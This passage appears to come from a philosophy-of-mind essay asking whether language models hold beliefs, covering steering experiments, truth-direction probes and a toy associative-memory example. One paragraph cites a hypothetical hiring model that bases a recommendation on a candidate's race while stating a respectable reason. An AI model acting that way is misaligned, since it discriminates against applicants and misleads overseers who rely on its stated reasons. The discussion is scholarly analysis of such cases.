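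"Ecological" here refers to whether a result from artificial conditions also holds in ordinary ones. A direction found with short sentences about cities may have no role when the model is writing a program or advising a patient. Steering can also push activations into patterns that never occur naturally, so an effect on the answers doesn't prove that the state normally has that effect. In the record player example, an experimenter would want to know whether models that represent "75 is bigger than 50" as false without steering make the same mistake.

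Herrmann and Levinstein have the opposite worry, that a language model's behaviour is too limited to reveal stable beliefs. The usual way to find out which of two events a person thinks more likely is to offer them a dollar if they pick the one that happens, but a model can't receive the money and may not care about it. Researchers can, however, see and change every activation in a model, which they can't do with a person. The use criterion already requires internal states to affect what the model does, so the disagreement is mainly about how much ordinary behaviour an experimenter has to examine before the criterion is met.

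A model's self-reports are a poor substitute for either kind of evidence. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) studied how models choose between options with different attributes. The models behaved as if some attributes mattered more than others, in a probabilistic way that depended on the situation, but they had only limited ability to state which attributes had driven their decisions. Freedman and Toni call this "superficial belief". For example, a model choosing between flats might consistently prefer low rent but say that it chose based on location.

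People also give wrong explanations of their choices, so this doesn't rule out belief. But it does mean that a thought log can't simply copy the reasons a model writes down. This matters in cases like Herrmann and Levinstein's example of a model that interviews job candidates. The model might base a recommendation on a candidate's race while giving a respectable reason, and only evidence about what affected the decision would reveal this.

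### Is a truth direction a belief?

The associative memory that stored where Ana and her brother live can also be used to score statements. Before Ana's move, her cue retrieves (1, 0.6, 0) for Lisbon, Madrid and Rome. Suppose another part of the network takes the dot product of this pattern and the pattern for the city named in a statement. "Ana lives in Lisbon" then scores 1, "Ana lives in Madrid" scores 0.6 and "Ana lives in Rome" scores 0. Her brother's cue retrieves (0.6, 1, 0), so "Ana's brother lives in Madrid" scores 1.

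The score behaves like a position on a truth direction, which in this network is a readout that many stored beliefs share. The comparison that computes the score stores no facts about anyone. If an experimenter removed Ana's association from the connection weights, the score for "Ana lives in Lisbon" would fall to 0, while "Her brother lives in Madrid" would still score 1. If the experimenter instead disabled the comparison, the network could no longer judge any statement but could still answer "Where does Ana live?" correctly.

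If language models work in a similar way, the truth direction would mark whether a statement is true, but it wouldn't hold any particular belief. The belief that Ana lives in Lisbon would have a stored part, which is the readiness to retrieve Lisbon when asked about Ana. When a statement about her city came up, the belief would also have an active part, with a pattern for the statement's content and a mark for its truth. Moving the activations along the truth direction would change the mark on whatever statement the model was processing. This fits the finding that after models were trained on false documents, probes made from ordinary statements classified most of the inserted facts as true. The training had apparently changed which statements were marked as true, and the existing direction still worked.

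Schouten and colleagues' result suggests that the truth direction does more than label sentences as true or false. If it helps the model infer one sentence from another, it contributes to the reasoning that beliefs take part in. A better test would disable the direction and compare how well the model labels statements with how well it plans and answers questions. If only the labeling failed, the direction would be a readout for judging sentences. If the model also planned worse whenever a plan depended on a fact, the direction would be part of how it uses its beliefs.

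Neither result would settle whether beliefs are separate in the way the argument for eliminativism requires, since a shared mark could attach to contents whether they were distinct or entangled. A dispositionalist, who takes believing to be a matter of how one tends to act and respond, could credit a model with beliefs even if it had no truth direction. Mendozza and Søgaard say their results align with some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism, and so support the view that language models can have propositional attitudes if one of those accounts is correct.
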